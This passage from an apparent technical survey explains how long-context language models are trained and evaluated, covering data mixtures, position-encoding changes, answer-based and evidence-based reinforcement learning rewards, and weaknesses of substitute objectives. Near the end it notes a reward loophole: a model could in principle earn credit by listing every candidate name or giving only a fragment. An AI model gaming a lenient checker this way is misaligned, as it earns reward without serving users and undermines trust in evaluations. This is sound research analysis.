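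In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) studied the choice of documents more systematically. In one experiment, they varied the share of long documents in the training text and measured both perplexity on the last 32,000 tokens of long books and the average score on long-context tasks. Perplexity kept improving as the share rose to 100 per cent, but the task score peaked at 60 per cent and then fell, so choosing the mixture by perplexity would have given a lower task score.

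Simple needle tests were no better a guide. Llama 3 8B trained with Fu and colleagues' recipe passed them perfectly but scored 23.1 on ranking documents by relevance, against 37.0 for Meta's own long-context model of the same size. Gao and colleagues therefore based their decisions on six kinds of task from HELMET. They also ran the tests after instruction tuning, because some improvements appeared only then. Before tuning, training on a very high share of long documents seemed to help with recall and question answering over retrieved passages. After tuning, models trained that way did much worse on both.

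Every run in the document comparisons trained Llama 3 8B with the same loss on 5 billion tokens, in sequences of 64,000 tokens. In the runs below, 60 per cent of the text was long and the rest was the same mixture of short texts.

| Long documents | Recall | Learning from examples | Average of six kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 84.1 | 67.5 | 50.9 |
| Scientific papers | 90.3 | 68.0 | 51.4 |
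| Code repositories | 99.2 | 61.2 | 52.3 |
| Books | 94.9 | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Books and code repositories | 96.0 | 73.9 | 54.6 |

To make the code documents, the team joined all the files of a software project without regard to which files depended on each other, so related files could end up far apart. The short text mattered almost as much as the long text. With the same books and code, the average ranged from 52.0 to 54.6 when only the mixture of short text changed.

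Training on documents longer than the test inputs also helped. Gao and colleagues took a model trained on 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64,000 tokens and trained it on 4 billion more, either at that length or in sequences of up to 512,000. When both versions were tested at 64,000 tokens, the one trained on longer sequences scored 98.5 on recall, compared with 95.0 for the other, and 32.9 on document ordering, compared with 28.0. Its advantage on two other tasks was half a point or less. Training on longer sequences takes far more compute for the same number of tokens. In the final recipe, 20 billion tokens took 2,200 GPU-hours at the shorter length and 12,200 at the longer one.

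Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation. If a model must learn dependencies at each distance from examples at that distance, longer documents supply more long-distance examples per token. Only half the tokens in a 64,000-token document have another token 32,000 positions before them, compared with 94 per cent in a 512,000-token document.

These experiments suggest that long-context training can be useful even with the average loss, since the same loss produced clearly better or worse models depending on the documents. Gao and colleagues didn't combine their best mixture with token weights, so the experiments don't show that a model trained with the average loss learns all it could from the documents.

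### Choosing documents with long dependencies

A long document needn't contain long dependencies. A product catalogue may run to 100,000 tokens without any entry helping to predict another. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several methods for finding more useful documents. One scores each document by how strongly its parts depend on each other, how far apart those parts are and how specific the dependence is. Another, LongAttn, is based on how a model's attention connects distant parts of the text. A third scores long texts by their coherence, cohesion and complexity.

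When long natural documents are scarce, developers can combine shorter ones. SPLICE joins documents that a search system finds similar, and Quest groups documents that could answer similar queries. Earlier text is more useful for predicting later text in these combinations than in random ones, though a shared topic links passages much more loosely than a repeated detail such as a brother's name.

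Selecting documents and weighting tokens are closely related. Helm and colleagues point out that giving a token a weight of zero has the same effect on the objective as leaving it out of the data, and a weight of two has the same effect as including it twice. Document selection applies one weight to every token in a document, so the true probabilities for the selected text still give the lowest loss.

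### Changing only the position encoding

Some improvements require no training. In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed how Qwen3 models represent position without changing any parameters. The models had a window of 32,768 tokens, and the team tested them on inputs up to four times that length.

Their method keeps ordinary positions for the nearest 2,048 tokens. For text further back, it divides each position by a whole number G and rounds down. G is the smallest number that fits the whole input into the original window. For an input of 131,072 tokens, G is 4, so position 100,000 becomes 25,000 and distant tokens share positions in groups of four. Each token still keeps its own key and value. For inputs that fit the original window, G is 1 and nothing changes.

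The largest model's RULER score, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, rose from 73.1 to 86.7 with a different position encoding. The training data, objective and parameters were identical, so the encoding must account for the difference. Ordinary next-token training had already taught the model to retrieve distant text, but its original position encoding kept it from using that ability on longer inputs. Tang and colleagues didn't run a matched comparison with methods that train on long documents, so their results don't show how much further training would add. In OlmPool, further training on long documents didn't make up for a poor architecture.

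### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning changes the objective more, because the reward depends on the whole answer. If the answer appears only in distant text, a model that writes fluently using only nearby text gets no reward.

In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with questions that require facts from several documents, and add unrelated documents until the input reaches about 16,000 tokens. They then hide the question and scatter pairs of random codes through the text, with each code leading to the next. The model gets the first code and must follow the chain to find the question before it can answer. Other chains lead to plausible but irrelevant questions.

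For each input the model writes eight answers, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The optimiser makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. On long questions that combine several documents, accuracy rose by 23.5 percentage points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 21.1 points for one with 14 billion. The models also improved on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, eight times the length used in training. During training they began to write a plan, look up each fact and check it again when it was uncertain.

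Wang and colleagues calculate their headline gains by comparing each trained model with its own starting point. The architecture stayed fixed, but the trained model had more compute and new data as well as a new objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. They also put 1,024 retrieval problems modelled on RULER into the training set, so the models' perfect results on needle tests aren't independent evidence of a general improvement.

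### When the reward gives too little guidance

An answer-based reward avoids the dilution that affects average loss, but it can be hard to learn from. If all eight answers are wrong, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. Wang and colleagues discarded questions that another model always or never answered correctly, and introduced the hidden questions only after easier training. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), an earlier framework, lengthens the inputs gradually. *LongR* (2026) first trains the model to imitate good examples of reasoning.

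Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, analyse the problem mathematically. They divide the input into passages and treat the choice of relevant passages as a separate step before the answer. They prove that the training signal for choosing one necessary passage is at most

p(1 − p) × δ × P

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the passage, δ is the most that the passage can add to the expected reward, and P is the probability that the model has already chosen the other passages that make it useful. Suppose a question needs four passages and the model chooses each with probability 1/10, independently. Then P for the fourth passage is 1/1000, and the model gets almost no credit for finding it because it rarely finds the other three.

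Their remedy is to reward the evidence too. The model lists the passages it considers relevant and then answers:

total reward = A + F × (0.1 + 0.9 × A)

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. F runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the list matches the relevant passages, giving more weight to including all of them than to leaving out irrelevant ones. A perfect list earns 0.1 with a wrong answer and 2 with a correct one.

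With only the answer reward, the share of relevant passages that the model found soon stopped rising during training, and its accuracy levelled off. With the added reward, both kept improving. The score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 73.2 to 88.9 on RULER's question-answering tasks, from about 40 to 46.5 on LongBench v2, and from 73.6 to 78.4 on LongReason, a test of reasoning over long inputs. Chen and colleagues report that their method beat the answer-only reward for all three base models tested. The answer-only version is a better control than the starting model because it also uses reinforcement learning. However, the new method uses extra information, a list of the relevant passages for each training question.

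A model that finds all the evidence would do well under either reward. The model trained with the answer-only reward stopped improving because that reward gave the optimiser so little signal, which is consistent with the underspecification view.

All these projects started with models that had already gone through pretraining, context extension and instruction tuning, so their results, like Astra's test scores, don't show how much the models had learned from next-token training alone.

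### New objectives as imperfect substitutes

A new objective is still a substitute for what users want, so a model can improve on it without becoming more useful. LongCE's token weights can also distort the model's predictions. Suppose "Anselm" and "him" are equally likely to come next given the whole text, but have probabilities of 1/10 and 9/10 given only the local text. A model with the right probabilities would calculate LongCE weights of 5 for "Anselm" and 0.56 for "him". With those weights held fixed, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives "Anselm" a probability of 90 per cent instead of the true 50 per cent. The objective can thus push a model to rely too much on distant text. Helm and colleagues note that equal weights would be preferable with unlimited data, because the true probabilities would then minimise the loss.

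Fang and colleagues found a gain on one benchmark that didn't carry over to another. They tried a faster way to calculate the weights, which added 36 per cent to the training time instead of 79 per cent. On LongEval, which tests whether a model can retrieve a number from a long list, the first model scored 56, compared with 24 under ordinary loss. On LongBench, whose tasks are more realistic, it scored 25.8, compared with 26.9 under ordinary loss.

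Gao and colleagues saw a similar split when they tried to teach long-context skills directly by mixing questions and summaries generated from long documents into the instruction-tuning data. When these made up 10 per cent of the data, the score for finding a value in a very long list rose from 65.7 to 70.3, but the average over all tasks fell from 55.7 to 53.9. At 50 per cent, the average fell to 43.3. Ordinary short conversations worked best. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) got slightly better results from the same base model by adding a second collection of general instructions. Gao and colleagues suspect that generated long examples help mainly when a model has had too little long-context training.

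Rewards for correct answers also have loopholes. Wang and colleagues accept an answer if it contains the reference answer or if the reference answer contains it. They chose this rule to allow for different wordings, and report that it works well. In principle, though, a model asked for the brother's name could earn the reward by listing every man in the novel or by giving only a fragment of the name, such as "An".

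A broad set of tasks can still miss a model's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues' final model, ProLong, had the best average on HELMET at 128,000 tokens among models of about its size. They then tested it on the paired claims about recent novels, which they had not used in developing it. It judged both claims correctly in 28.4 per cent of pairs for books shorter than 75,000 tokens, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and in 17 per cent for books of 75,000 to 127,000 tokens.
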